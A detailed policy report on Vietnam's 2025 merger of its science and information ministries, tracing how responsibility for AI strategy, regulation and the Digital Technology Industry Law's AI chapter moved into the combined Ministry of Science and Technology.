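# Vietnam's Ministry of Science and Technology and Its 2025 Merger with the Ministry of Information and Communications

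## Two ministries with a share in AI, and the decision to merge them

Vietnam's Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) is responsible for research, technology and innovation. When it merged with the Ministry of Information and Communications (MIC) on 1 March 2025, it took on telecommunications, information technology and "digital transformation", the official term for moving administration, business and daily life onto digital systems. Nguyễn Mạnh Hùng, previously the MIC minister, ran the combined ministry until April 2026. In 2025 the National Assembly, Vietnam's legislature, passed a law on the digital technology industry and later one on artificial intelligence (AI), both in the merged ministry's field.

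Before the merger, no ministry was responsible for AI as a whole. The old MOST dealt with science in general, including research programmes, university laboratories, high technology, intellectual property and start-ups. MIC was formed in 2007 by merging the post and telecommunications ministry with the information side of the culture ministry. It regulated newspapers, publishing, broadcasting, the post, the radio spectrum, the internet and information technology, and oversaw more than 50,000 digital technology firms. Khánh An's *Minister of Information and Communications talks about merging* reports Hùng's explanation that MOST managed the development of technology in general, while MIC managed information and digital technology. Hùng said MIC should have been called the Ministry of Information Technology and Communications, but the National Assembly struck out "technology" because MOST already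 had the word in its name.

### How a Party resolution becomes a ministry's task

Vietnam is a one-party state, and major policies usually start inside the Communist Party. State bodies treat resolutions of the Party's Central Committee, or of the Politburo, the smaller body that leads it, as instructions, even though these resolutions are not laws. The National Assembly passes the laws and decides which ministries exist. The government fills in the detail by decree. A decree sets each ministry's powers of "state management", the Vietnamese legal term for authority to make policy, regulate, license and inspect in a field. Decisions by the Prime Minister and individual ministers rank below decrees.

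Vietnam's AI strategy originated in a Politburo resolution on the "Fourth Industrial Revolution", adopted in September 2019. The government responded with an action programme in April 2020, and on 26 January 2021 a deputy prime minister signed the strategy for the Prime Minister as Decision 127. The Minister of Science and Technology had proposed it, which helps to explain why MOST got the coordinating role.

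### The division of AI in the 2021 strategy

Vietnam's Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) published the decision in English as *The National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence Research, Development and Application Through 2030* (2021). The strategy aimed to bring Vietnam into the top four countries in ASEAN, Southeast Asia's regional bloc, and the top 50 in the world for AI research and use by 2030. It gave tasks to seventeen bodies, with MOST as the "focal point". The other ministries and the provinces had to report to MOST by 15 December each year, and MOST reported to the Prime Minister and was to review progress up to 2025. MOST could collect reports and coordinate the work, but each ministry still carried out its own part under its existing functions.

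MOST and MIC had the two longest lists, and they ran side by side through much of the same ground.

| Field | Old MOST | MIC |
|---|---|---|
| Legal texts | Intellectual property in AI | Electronic transactions, data sharing, test environments, technical standards for AI products |
| Data | Community data projects; open data sets for AI research | Lists of databases for public bodies to share; the National Data Portal; a data-sharing framework for private firms |
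| Computing | Research projects on local platforms for high-performance and cloud computing | Building such platforms with private partners; promoting the use of domestic ones |
| Products | A national AI research programme; work on language processing, computer vision and robots | Incentives for AI in digital transformation; encouraging technology groups to develop Vietnamese AI products |
| People | Research groups and laboratories at public universities; AI training and innovation centres | Short courses for researchers, technicians and managers; public awareness campaigns |

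Roughly, MOST was to promote the invention of AI and MIC its use. The division is clear in the first row, where only MIC was responsible for test environments ("sandboxes"), in which firms try out a product under separate rules. The duties overlap in the lower rows, where both ministries were to foster domestic computing platforms and open up data. Both were also to bring about distinctively Vietnamese AI products, MOST by getting companies to order research from institutes and universities, and MIC by encouraging technology companies to do the research themselves.

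An annex to the strategy settled some of this by naming a lead body for each of five large programmes. MOST led two, the national research programme and the open data sets. MIC led the support for AI companies, with MOST as its partner. The defence ministry, the Ministry of Public Security (police and internal security) and the Vietnam Academy of Science and Technology were to build three national centres for data storage and high-performance computing, while MOST and MIC coordinated.

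Nobody was given the task of writing a general law on AI. MOST had intellectual property, MIC had sandboxes and standards, the Ministry of Public Security had privacy, human rights and cybersecurity, and the Ministry of Justice had legal liability. A company could reasonably have expected any of the four to regulate its AI system one day. Asia Society's *Viet Nam* points out that the strategy also makes no explicit mention of ethics.

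### Two sets of AI rules in 2024

Both ministries began to fill that gap in 2024, in different ways. MIC began with its sandboxes. At a press conference on 8 April, MIC official Nguyễn Phú Tiến described work on technical standards and on decrees and circulars for data sharing and AI testing, according to Viet Nam News' *Building of legal corridor for AI development, application underway* (2024). On 25 April, MIC announced that its National Digital Transformation Department would complete the additional legal documents and set up a testing framework for AI, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Vietnam*. Viet Nam News' *Vietnam urged to build legal corridor for AI industry* (2024) adds that the department was to run pilots of virtual assistants and of large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, and to build a benchmark for judging the models' quality.

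A week later, on 3 May, the Minister of Information and Communications approved an AI action plan for the ministry's field. According to Nguyen's *By the year 2030, 100% of online public services in Vietnam*, AI was to support 30% of fully online public services by the end of 2024 and all of them by 2030, and the number of officials and state-company experts with AI training was to rise from 100 to 1,000. By then MIC was also drafting a law on the digital technology industry, and the version it published for consultation in July 2024 had a section on AI.

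MOST took up AI ethics. On 11 June 2024 its minister issued Decision 1290, a guide to principles for researching and developing responsible AI systems. The guide calls on developers to make their systems transparent and explainable, test them for safety, protect privacy, and remain accountable for what they build. The law firm Baker McKenzie stresses in *Vietnam* that the guide is voluntary. In August, according to BIIA's *Viet Nam Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report*, MOST also took the lead in a national AI readiness assessment under a UNESCO method.

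So MOST, which coordinated the national strategy, had issued advisory principles, while MIC was drafting binding rules. The two texts also overlapped. Only weeks after MOST issued its principles, MIC's bill included ethical standards for AI, along with prohibited practices and a scheme for grading risk, according to a summary by the legal publisher Conventus Law.

The evidence suggests that MOST and MIC duplicated each other's work on AI, but no published account describes them fighting over it. VOV World's *Vietnam considers regulations to promote AI ethics* reports that Bùi Thế Duy, then a deputy minister at MOST, said ethical AI would need cooperation between MOST, MIC and the Ministry of Public Security. That is the closest anyone came in public to discussing how the ministries' roles were divided. In *Vietnam's AI Strategy*, published in February 2026, the public policy professor Vu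 criticized data kept inside single ministries, duplicated pilot projects and incentives that reward fragmentation. But Vu was describing the whole government, a year after the merger, and singled out no pair of ministries. The lack of reports is only weak evidence that there was no dispute, because the Vietnamese press works under state control, and two of the outlets best placed to report one, VietNamNet and VnExpress, belonged to MIC and MOST respectively.

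### From Resolution 18 to the December plan

The decision to merge started from Resolution 18, which the Party's Central Committee adopted in 2017 to slim down the state apparatus, not from AI or technology. Tô Lâm, who became the Party's General Secretary in August 2024, made the resolution the basis of a sweeping reorganisation. On 1 December 2024 the Politburo and the Party Secretariat held a national conference on it, where the leadership announced proposals to merge five ministries and two government agencies into others (VnEconomy, 2024). Lê Minh Hưng, head of the Party's organisation commission, said the purpose of joining MIC and MOST was state management of "science and technology and digital transformation", in the words of Lao Động's *Merger plan, reducing 5 ministries and 2 agencies under the Government*. Some of their other work would go to the ministries for culture and education.

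The government's steering committee on Resolution 18 turned this into a plan within days. LawNet's *Plan for the restructuring and streamlining of the organizational structure* identifies it as Plan 141 of 6 December 2024, while VietNamNet's *Two ministries merge to drive digital transformation and efficiency* reports that Deputy Prime Minister Nguyễn Hòa Bình signed a Plan 140 containing the same merger. Finance was to absorb planning and investment, while construction would merge with transport, agriculture with environment, and home affairs with labour. The plan noted overlaps between the agriculture and environment ministries in managing water, river basins and biodiversity, but none between MOST and MIC. It provided only that one ministry would do what the two had done.

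The first two names proposed for the merged ministry were "Ministry of Science, Technology and Digital Transformation" and the same name with "and Communications" at the end. A few days later, at a meeting with both ministries on 11 December, Deputy Prime Minister Hồ Đức Phớc suggested the better-known "Ministry of Science, Technology and Communications", according to Phạm's *Merge the original status of the Ministry of Information and Communications*. He also suggested "Ministry of Technology and Communications". Phớc wanted a short, memorable name that kept to the "common denominator" and left the list of functions to the decree.

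By then the two ministries had a joint steering committee, which had first met the day before. They had agreed to cut their combined 48 units (26 from MIC and 22 from MOST) to 34 and to balance appointments between the two sides. Phớc praised them for being willing to "share and suffer losses". Hùng had addressed staff worries at a briefing on 9 December, covered in VietNamNet's *Merging Vietnam's MIC and MST*. He told officials that the two ministries were equally important, and that leaders should meet their staff and explain the changes, because solidarity was essential "to prevent any conflicts" that the merger might cause.

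### Official reasons, and Resolution 57

Phớc's case for the merger was mostly administrative. He said it would save resources, end overlapping and duplicated tasks, and make policies more consistent, but did not specify which tasks overlapped. The same argument was used for every merger in the programme, and outsiders accepted it in general terms. The UN's office in Vietnam agreed in *Prime Minister Briefing with Diplomatic Corps on Government Restructuring* that consolidating ministries clarifies responsibilities and reduces duplication, but warned that such reforms disrupt staff and habits and can delay services.

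On 29 December, Hùng argued that the merger would let the 50,000 digital firms in MIC's sector get MOST's research results sooner and turn them into products. This claim is more specific to the two ministries than Phớc's, and it fits the 2021 division of AI tasks rather well, since that division had put the laboratories under one minister and support for AI companies under another.

A week earlier, on 22 December 2024, the Politburo had issued Resolution 57, which made science and technology, innovation and digital transformation the main pillars of national development. Hùng explained the three as a sequence in which science supplies knowledge and tools, innovation turns them into ideas and solutions, and digital transformation turns those into products and services that people use. MOST had been responsible for science and MIC for digital transformation, with innovation linking the two,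 so the merged ministry would be the "core force" for carrying out the resolution. He also compared Resolution 57 to Resolution 10, the Party's farm reform of the 1980s, saying that the earlier resolution "liberated labor" and the new one "liberates creativity". Vietnam's Ministry of Science and Technology's *Nguyen Manh Hung appointed Minister of Science and Technology* (2025) repeats the remark.

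MOST's minister, Huỳnh Thành Đạt, was more sober at his ministry's year-end conference. He presented the merger as following from the directives on Resolution 18 and warned that the new ministry would face many difficulties in carrying out Resolution 57, according to SGGP's *Ministries' merger signals new focus on innovation, digital transformation*. SGGP also reports that both ministries had helped Party bodies prepare Resolution 57.

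The Party leadership announced the merger three weeks before the Politburo issued Resolution 57, so the resolution cannot have been its formal basis, although people in both ministries knew the resolution was coming. The order to merge came from Resolution 18, and Resolution 57 gave the new ministry work to do. AI was at most a minor consideration. None of these officials, in their reported remarks, cited the split in AI policy as a reason for the merger.

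### The votes of February 2025

Under the timetable, the Party's Politburo was to review the proposals in mid-January, the National Assembly was to vote in late February, and the government was to issue decrees on each ministry's functions by 15 March. The process moved slightly faster than planned.

On 5 February Kim Loan (2025) reported on the government's portal that the plan had gone to the National Assembly. It would cut the number of ministries from 18 to 14 and the number of agencies of ministerial rank from four to three. The merged body's name no longer included "Communications" and was now the Ministry of Science and Technology. Officials gave no public explanation for the change. In December Hùng had defended "communications" as a word that meant both telecommunications and the media. One likely reason for dropping it is that oversight of the press and publishing was due to move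 to the culture ministry, so the second meaning would no longer apply.

On 17 February the Politburo moved Đạt to a Party post, as deputy head of its commission for propaganda and mass mobilisation, which left Hùng as the only minister from the two merging ministries. The next day the National Assembly, in an extraordinary session, adopted Resolution 176 on the structure of the government and Resolution 177 on its size, which set the cabinet at 25 members, including 14 ministers, as Viet Nam News' *National Assembly approves new Governmental structure* (2025) reported. That afternoon the deputies approved Hùng as Minister of Science and Technology, in a secret ballot according to VietNamNet's *Vietnam appoints four new ministers following government restructuring*. The old ministries kept working until 28 February, and the new one opened on 1 March with its powers set out in Decree 55.

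## What the merger moved, and when AI entered the ministry's mandate

The government issued the new ministry's founding decree on 2 March 2025 and made it effective from 1 March, the day the ministry opened. The Government of Vietnam's *Decree 55/2025/ND-CP functions, tasks, powers and organizational structure* (2025) opens with a list of the fields under the ministry's state management, followed by 37 clauses of tasks. Fifteen of the clauses deal with one field each. The first seven cover fields from the old MOST and the other eight cover fields from MIC, with very little blending of the two.

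| Field | Came from | What the ministry could do |
|---|---|---|
| Research and technology | Old MOST | Run national research programmes, certify high-tech companies, vet the technology in investment projects |
| Innovation and start-ups | Old MOST | Support incubators and technology exchanges, recognise innovation centres |
| Research institutes and staff | Old MOST | Plan the network of public institutes, train researchers, build the national science database |
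| Intellectual property | Old MOST | Organise the registration of industrial property, settle disputes over it |
| Standards and measurement | Old MOST | Issue national standards, inspect product quality, manage labels and barcodes |
| Atomic energy | Old MOST | Plan its use, regulate radiation and nuclear safety |
| Post | MIC | Set prices and quality for public postal services, manage stamps and postal codes |
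| Telecommunications and the internet | MIC | Control charges, allocate numbers and ".vn" domain names, oversee competition |
| Radio frequencies | MIC | Plan the spectrum, issue permits, register satellite orbits |
| Digital technology and semiconductor industries | MIC | Design investment incentives, list key products, set skill standards |
| Digital transformation, economy and society | MIC | Coordinate other ministries, rate ministries and provinces each year |
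| Digital government | MIC | Run shared platforms and the government's cloud, supervise data sharing between public bodies |
| Electronic transactions | MIC | Regulate digital signatures and the firms that certify them |

The new ministry inherited several overlaps. It had one set of policies for high-tech companies and parks, from the old MOST, and another for digital technology companies and parks, from MIC. It also had two mandates for conformity assessment (checking products against standards), one for goods in general and one for digital products. After March 2025 Hùng could settle these overlaps alone, whereas previously two ministers would have had to negotiate.

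Decree 55 does not mention artificial intelligence, although its opening list includes the "digital technology industry" and its tasks include semiconductors. The government seems not to have explained the omission. One likely reason is that both ministries had been treating AI as part of a larger subject. MIC had put it in the digital technology bill. The old MOST had issued standards on the life cycle and quality of AI systems, as the law firm Tilleke & Gibbins notes in *AI Regulations Come into Focus in Vietnam's Draft Law*, and the ministry's draft Law on Science, Technology and Innovation of December 2024 included guidance on AI research. The drafters of the decree could have assumed that one heading or another covered AI.

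Despite the omission, the ministry could still work on AI through research, standards, the digital technology industry or "strategic technologies", a category that the decree leaves undefined. It could also draft laws for the government and take on any other task that the government or the Prime Minister assigned. The order to write a separate AI law presumably came under these general powers. IAPP's *Vietnam's draft AI law* (2025), from an association of privacy professionals, dates that order to late August 2025, six months after the ministry opened.

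### What left MIC

Some of MIC's work went to other ministries. The Ministry of Culture, Sports and Tourism received its powers over the press and publishing, along with the offices that exercised them, according to VnExpress' *Bộ Khoa học và Công nghệ có 25 đầu mối*. The Ministry of Public Security took over responsibility for network security (VietNamNet, 2025). Decree 55 gave MIC's Authority of Information Security up to three months to wind up its finances, property and staffing. MIC's newspaper, VietNamNet, was to go to the Ministry of Ethnic and Religious Affairs, and Hùng had to submit the transfer to the competent authorities that month. The merged ministry kept VnExpress, the old MOST's newspaper.

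The reorganisation brought most digital technology policy into one ministry but moved part of it, security, to the Ministry of Public Security. This transfer matters most for AI. The 2021 strategy had already made the Ministry of Public Security responsible for cybersecurity and privacy in AI, and MIC's civilian security authority was now closing. The merged ministry kept only small parts of the security work. It was responsible for the safety of telecommunications infrastructure, but had to coordinate with the Ministry of Public Security on information security in telecommunications. It also managed the supervision of systems used for electronic transactions.

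### The units that handled AI

None of the 25 units in Decree 55 had AI in its name, and the decree left the minister to define most units' duties. The best public evidence of who worked on AI is therefore who spoke publicly about it.

Officials from the National Institute of Digital Technology and Digital Transformation often spoke publicly about the AI Law. Its director, Hồ Đức Thắng, told a semiconductor exhibition on 8 November 2025 that the minister had submitted the bill the day before (VietNamNet, *Artificial intelligence law submitted to parliament marks tech policy milestone*). *Vietnam's Law on AI expected to be issued* (Bảo Bình, 2025) also quotes Thắng on the bill. After the National Assembly passed it, the institute's deputy director, Trần Văn Sơn, presented the law at the ministry's year-end briefing (VietNamNet, *New AI law marks turning point for Vietnam's digital economy*).

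This institute is a "public non-business unit", the Vietnamese term for a state service body such as an institute, college or newspaper. It is not one of the 25 units in Decree 55. Hạo Thiên reports in *List of public non-business units under the Ministry of Science and Technology* that a later decision, No. 37, listed 14 more of these bodies under the ministry, including the institute, the Vietnam Internet Center and the National Technology Innovation Fund. Such bodies support the ministry's regulatory work, while the administrative departments help the minister carry it out. The institute's prominence is therefore better evidence of where the ministry had its expertise than of who would enforce the law.

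Two deputy ministers also spoke publicly on AI policy. Bùi Hoàng Phương set out the plans for legislation on 26 September 2025 at Vietnam's AI Day, which VnExpress organised under the ministry's auspices (VietnamPlus, *Vietnam moves towards comprehensive legal framework for AI*, 2025). Phạm Đức Long responded on behalf of the drafting agency at a workshop on the bill, according to the ministry's own journal, VJST (2025). Both had come from MIC (VietNamNet, 2025), while the other three deputy ministers were already at the old MOST. Former MIC leaders, including Hùng, the minister, were the main public voices on AI legislation. That does not establish who wrote the drafts, and the old MOST's side was still responsible for standards, research programmes and intellectual property.

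The administrative department closest to AI was probably the Authority of Information Technology Industry, which also came from MIC. The evidence is indirect and comes from the decree that replaced Decree 55.

### AI in Decree 225

Decree 225 took effect on 1 July 2026, sixteen months after the merger. *The Ministry of Science and Technology has 25 units* (Vân Trường, 2026) lists the ministry's functions under the decree, and "artificial intelligence" is now a separate item between the application of information technology and electronic transactions. The decree also creates a Department of Digital Technology and Artificial Intelligence.

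Under the transitional rules, several existing units, including the information technology industry department, keep working until the minister defines the duties of several new or renamed units. The two groups are listed in parallel, with the information technology industry department in the same position as the AI department. The AI department therefore looks like its successor with a wider remit, which suggests that the ministry put AI in the department that had been developing the digital industry.

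The total stayed at 25 units. The list no longer includes the ministry's Inspectorate, which reduces the administrative units from 22 to 21, but it now includes the ministry's science journal, which raises the public units from three to four.

The new wording mostly brought the ministry's formal description into line with work it had been doing for more than a year. Under Decree 55, the ministry could already issue circulars, grant licences and carry out inspections in the fields it managed. Naming AI as one of those fields removes any doubt that these general powers extend to it. But the AI Law, in force since 1 March 2026, had already given the ministry specific powers over AI.

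### Four counts of the same ministry

Officials published at least four figures for the size of the merged ministry, and they do not measure the same thing.

| Date | Before | After | Cut | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 48 | 34 | 29% | "Units" of the two ministries; a target |
| February 2025 | 42 | 26 | 38.1% | "Key departments" |
| March 2025 | Not given | 25 | Not given | Units named in Decree 55: 22 administrative and three public |
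| March 2026 | 75 | 41 | 45% | All "affiliated units" |

The December target comes from Phạm. The February figures come from Vietnam's Ministry of Science and Technology, which gave only the result and the cut of 16, so the starting figure of 42 is the sum of those two. That is six lower than the December total, possibly because the ministry had left out units that were about to move elsewhere. The figure of 41 comes from VJST's *Merging of two Ministries sets new foundation for Vietnamese science and technology* (2026), a report on the ministry's first-year review, and must cover a much wider group. Decree 55's 25 units and Decision 37's 14 service bodies add up to 39, and VJST gives no breakdown to explain the other two.

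None of the percentages accurately measures savings, because MIC's original units included some that the government moved to other ministries, such as the culture ministry, where they still cost the state money. Many of the remaining reductions came from combining offices. *The Ministry of Science and Technology announces the decision on organization* (Minh Hạnh, 6 March 2025) reported that the ministry had merged six pairs of general offices, such as those for personnel, legal affairs and international cooperation, as well as the two information technology centres. It closed only two units, MIC's science and technology department and its information security authority.

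Between the merger and the review, staff fell by about 9%, from over 6,900 to approximately 6,289, while the number of units fell by 45%. The average unit grew from roughly 90 people to more than 150. VJST attributes the fall in staff to transfers, retirements and the restructuring of posts, so some of these people probably still work for the state. In February 2025 the ministry had given a far lower figure of 3,384, made up of 1,072 civil servants and 2,312 public employees. That count probably left out many of the institutes and colleges, and it cannot be used as a baseline for the 6,289.

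### The first-year record

At its review on 13 March 2026, the ministry reported that it had completed 10 laws in the year, and that the sector's revenue had risen by about 25% and its contribution to GDP by more than 35%. Hùng compared the ministry to a one-year-old child that had survived "the most fragile and difficult stage of life". He thought a shared culture and way of working mattered more than the new structure.

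VJST's account gives no baseline or method for the economic figures, and an industry's growth is weak evidence about the ministry in charge of it. The account's task figures are also inconsistent. It reports that the ministry received 1,686 tasks between March 2025 and February 2026 and completed 1,447 "on schedule", or "approximately 71%", but 1,447 is 86% of 1,686. Perhaps 1,447 was the total number of tasks finished and 71% the share finished on time, but nothing in the account confirms this. The ministry would have missed the deadline on nearly 490 tasks if the 71% figure is right, compared with 239 if the rate was 86%.

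Six weeks later, on 22 April 2026, Lê Minh Hưng chaired a working session with the ministry. He had explained the merger's purpose for the Party in December 2024 and was now Prime Minister. According to Index.vn (2026), Hưng told the ministry to finish 16 overdue tasks promptly as part of its work for April. Sixteen is less than 1% of 1,686, so the order does not by itself contradict the ministry's claim of good performance. The two figures may also come from different lists, and the 16 tasks were still unfinished, whereas the ministry's percentage also depends on tasks it finished late.

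More damagingly, Hưng said that some guiding documents for laws were still missing, though he praised the basic policy framework. VGP's *Viet Nam to prioritize funding for strategic, core technologies* (2026), from the government's news service, reports that the ministry prepared 10 laws, 35 decrees and 60 decisions in 2025 and the first quarter of 2026. But it had yet to deliver three decrees and two prime ministerial decisions to guide the laws on digital transformation and AI, and Hưng wanted them in April. The AI Law had then been in force for seven weeks.

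Index.vn also reports that Hưng found the links between research, application, training and the market still weak, and the commercialisation of research below requirements. Closer links between research and the market were the benefit Hùng had most clearly promised from the merger. In March 2025 he said it would give 74,000 digital technology companies direct access to research, though MIC had put their number at just over 50,000 the previous December. The merger had produced little of this benefit after a year, but that is a short time to turn laboratory results into products, so Hưng's criticism does not show that the idea was wrong.

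Delays were also common outside the ministry. In August 2025 a deputy prime minister complained of slow progress across ministries, with 286 tasks due in the second half of the year, and asked MOST for fuller reporting, according to Lao Động's *Slow progress in implementing science and technology development tasks*. VietnamPlus' *PM directs acceleration of scientific, technological development, digital transformation* (2025) reported that by 28 October, 51 tasks under the government's action programme were overdue and only 39.98% of online public services worked end to end, against a target of 80%. In May 2026 Hưng was still chairing meetings about delayed tasks and policies that VietnamPlus' *PM demands breakthrough tech results, warns against superficial action* called "fragmented and overlapping".

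In June the government assigned the Ministry of Public Security to report slow science and technology tasks to the Prime Minister, according to *Report to the Prime Minister on the list of tasks* (Phạm, 2026). The merger may have contributed to MOST's own delays, since its deputy ministers said at the March review that they had been restructuring while taking on many new missions. Hưng did not blame the merger in his reported remarks.

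### One ministry to promote and regulate

Hưng's criticism came from elsewhere in the state. No independent evaluation of the ministry's first year seems to be public. The closest is *Vietnamese Government Restructuring* (2025), a forecast by the law firm Tilleke & Gibbins from the week after the merger. It gives a specific example of the overlap that officials had mentioned only in general terms. MIC and the old MOST had shared jurisdiction over internet domain name disputes, which sometimes complicated the procedure. The firm expected one ministry to handle these disputes more smoothly, but it also expected the ministry's inspectors to enforce industrial property rights more slowly for a while.

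A more basic objection is that a ministry responsible for an industry's growth has a reason to go easy on rules that might slow it. Under Decree 55, the ministry planned incentives for digital technology companies and also managed the quality of their products. A separate clause let it represent the state as an owner of state enterprises, so it could in principle be promoter, regulator and shareholder at once.

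The ministry's AI funding makes the conflict more concrete, because the ministry may have to investigate harm caused by a product it paid for. Its National Technology Innovation Fund (NATIF) plans to contract about 15 key AI projects in 2026 and around 50 a year from 2027, according to Việt Nam News' *Việt Nam offers up to $150,000 to accelerate enterprise AI adoption* (2026). Tilleke & Gibbins reports a plan to spend at least 40% of the fund's budget on AI, with priority for smaller firms and vouchers for AI products developed in Vietnam.

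The ministry already has a similar arrangement in nuclear energy. In March 2025 it merged its atomic energy department with its radiation and nuclear safety department, although international practice is to keep the nuclear power safety regulator separate from the industry's promoters.

No critic appears to have raised this objection with the ministry in public, so there is no direct reply. A partial defence is that the merger did not create the problem. MIC had both regulated and promoted digital companies for years, and the merger added the old MOST's research money and standards. Officials treat the two aims as compatible. When the ministry responded in September 2026 to an international call to slow AI development, it said Vietnam would keep pursuing AI's benefits while building its capacity to govern the risks (Việt Nam News, *Science ministry responds to global call to slow AI development*,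 2026). That is a reasonable goal for a government, but it leaves open whether the same ministry should do both jobs.

In June 2026 a deputy prime minister asked whether Vietnam needed a proposed National Artificial Intelligence Development Fund, one of the ministry's tools for promoting AI, when several funds already existed (Việt Nam News, *Deputy PM urges faster completion of science, technology, digital transformation regulations*, 2026). He wanted to avoid creating more administrative bodies.

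## The Digital Technology Industry Law: begun in one ministry, finished in another

The merger took place while the Law on the Digital Technology Industry (DTI Law) was halfway through the National Assembly. MIC had drafted the bill, and Hùng had defended it before the Assembly as MIC's minister. By the time the Assembly passed it on 14 June 2025, he was Minister of Science and Technology, and the law made his new ministry responsible for the industry. The law also contained Vietnam's first general rules for AI systems, which applied for only two months.

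### MIC's bill in 2024

The bill was part of a plan to break up the Law on Information Technology of 2006. According to Phạm's *Vietnam must be in the leading group in digital technology*, Hùng told the Assembly that the old law had three parts. A 2015 law already covered network security, the new bill would cover industry development, and he expected a later law to cover e-government. After that, Vietnam might no longer need the 2006 law.

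The consultation draft of July 2024, which Cần Thơ city put online, classed AI as a new digital technology, along with big data, cloud computing and blockchain. By early September the text had reached version 4.0. IFPI, the recording industry's international federation, sent its *Comments on the Draft Law on Digital Technology Industry (Version 4.0)* (2024) to MIC and to the Assembly's Committee on Science, Technology and Environment, which later revised the bill.

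The Government submitted the bill to the Assembly on 25 September, and Hùng presented it to the Standing Committee, the Assembly's permanent body, on 8 October. The bill had eight chapters and 73 articles, with one chapter on semiconductors and another on AI. *Digital technology law to drive economic and technology breakthroughs* (Hồng, 2024) reports Hùng's main argument, that Vietnamese firms should move gradually from assembly and outsourcing to designing their own products and mastering core technologies, and that the law would give them the conditions to do so.

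Members of the Standing Committee had several doubts about the bill, according to SGGP's *Vietnam to legalize regulations on artificial intelligence*. Some wanted to know how it related to the 2006 law. Vũ Hồng Thanh, who chaired the Assembly's Economic Committee, found the incentives too traditional for a digital industry and the references to the Investment Law unclear. Lê Quang Huy, the science committee's chairman, reported that some people thought the AI provisions basically reasonable but wanted more on ethics and limiting risks. Others wanted the bill to do more to promote AI, and proposed opening state data to companies with AI research projects and encouraging state agencies to use AI from domestic firms.

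Hùng answered the deputies' questions in the full Assembly on 30 November. He distinguished information technology, which processes information and mainly automates existing work, from digital technology, which processes data and draws new value from it. He gave this as the reason for a new law instead of an amendment to the old one. But the distinction is hard to draw in practice, and the final law does not keep it, since it defines digital technology as tools for handling "information and digital data".

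His other argument had more influence on the text. He said that for matters still developing, the law should set general principles and leave the details to the Government, so that the rules could change quickly. He named AI and digital assets as the two subjects the bill treated this way. The next day, the Party leadership announced its proposal to merge his ministry.

### A new ministry in the text

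MIC was still defending the bill on 6 January 2025, when legislators discussed a revised version. According to VietNamNet, the Assembly's chairman, Trần Thanh Mẫn, said the bill had to fit Resolution 57 and asked for priority for AI, blockchain and semiconductors. Bùi Hoàng Phương, then a deputy minister at MIC, replied that the bill's special incentives for key technologies already reflected the resolution.

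The handover was probably easier because the Assembly's science committee had by then taken charge of revising the bill. *Bảng so sánh dự thảo Luật Công nghiệp công nghệ số* (National Assembly of Vietnam, 2025) compares the Government's bill with the committee's revision, which makes the merged MOST answerable to the Government for state management of the digital technology industry. Hùng and Phương also moved to the merged ministry, so the bill kept its political sponsors.

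The next draft, dated 29 April 2025, has seven chapters and 57 articles. Bình Phước province published it ahead of the Assembly's session in May. The final law has six chapters and 51 articles, and leaves out the chapter that set detailed rules for sandboxes. That chapter allowed trials of up to two years, with one extension of up to two more, and excused companies and officials from some liability if something went wrong for reasons outside their control. The final law instead has one short article that refers companies to the law on science, technology and innovation.

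That was the old MOST's law, so the merged ministry was responsible for both bills, and the Assembly passed them in the same session. Two ministers no longer had to agree on which bill should contain the sandbox rules. This may be the merger's clearest effect on the DTI Law, although the Assembly could have made the same choice without the merger.

The final text also omits most of the draft's tax figures. The April draft would have halved corporate income tax for 15 years on qualifying chip design projects and let chip manufacturers deduct 150% of their infrastructure spending. The law instead mostly refers to the laws on tax, land and investment, including the Investment Law, a reference that Thanh had found unclear in October.

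### The vote

The Assembly adopted the law with 441 of 445 deputies voting in favour, according to VietnamPlus' *Law on Digital Technology Industry, amended Law on Chemicals adopted*. Tuoi Tre News' *Vietnam pioneers world's first dedicated law on digital technology industry* (2025) specifies that the 445 were the deputies present. The votes in favour were therefore 99.1% of those present, but some reports give 92.26%, which is the share of all deputies. Viet Nam News' *National Assembly passes 13 key laws and resolutions* uses the same method for another law of that session, which also received 441 votes, or "92.26 per cent of total NA members". Both percentages are right if the Assembly had 478 members.

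Two days later, MOST's website carried an article calling Vietnam the first country with a separate law on the digital technology industry (Vietnam's Ministry of Science and Technology's *National Assembly adopts Law on Digital Technology Industry* (2025)). In November, Hùng had said only that Vietnam would be among the first. The article also gives a target of 150,000 digital technology companies by 2035, which does not appear in the law.

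### What the law covers

The National Assembly's *Law on Digital Technology Industry* (2025) is mostly about promoting the industry. Companies that make key digital products, write software, develop AI systems, design or manufacture chips, or build AI data centres qualify for special investment incentives. Provinces may pay part of the cost of some factories, equipment and AI data centres. Highly qualified staff can be exempted from personal income tax on certain kinds of work for five years, and foreigners among them can get renewable five-year residence cards. The main articles on funding and incentives took effect on 1 July 2025, six months before the rest of the law.

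The law's chapter on semiconductors requires MOST to draft a national semiconductor strategy for the Prime Minister and lets chip manufacturers import used production lines that meet the ministry's criteria. Another chapter recognises digital assets, such as cryptocurrency tokens, as property under the Civil Code, but excludes securities and digital forms of official money. It leaves the choice of regulator and most of the rules to the Government. Phương had told legislators in January that the Ministry of Justice's earlier efforts had produced no detailed regulations on these assets.

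Article 5 of the adopted law names MOST as the responsible ministry, and the law's provisions on who manages the industry do not mention MIC. A policy tracker still lists MIC as responsible.

### The AI chapter

The chapter on AI, Articles 41 to 45, relied on a definition in Article 3. That article defined an AI system as a machine-based system with some degree of autonomy that was able to adapt after deployment and inferred from its inputs how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The wording is close to the definition in the European Union's AI Act.

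Article 41 set out principles for developing, providing and using AI. Systems had to serve people, respect human rights and treat people fairly. They also had to be transparent and explainable, stay under human control, and comply with the rules on cybersecurity, personal data and consumer protection. Those responsible had to manage risks throughout a system's life.

Article 43 singled out two kinds of AI system for closer control. A high-risk system could seriously harm people's health or rights, the public interest or social order. A "large-impact" system had many purposes, users and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and a large volume of data. The second category would fit the general-purpose models behind popular chatbots, but the law set no minimum number of users or parameters.

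The law also gave only headings for what the companies had to do, such as technical requirements, data governance and supervision, and required the Government to supply the content. Article 45 applied these requirements to organisations that provided or used high-risk and large-impact systems. Developers who did not market their systems had to follow only the principles.

| Rule | Who was to issue it |
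|---|---|
| National AI strategy | The Prime Minister, on a draft by MOST |
| Requirements for high-risk and large-impact systems | The Government |
| Guidance on the principles | Each minister, for the sectors under that ministry |
| List of AI-made products that need a label | The Minister of Science and Technology |
| Technical regulations for digital products | The Minister of Science and Technology, and other ministers for their own sectors |

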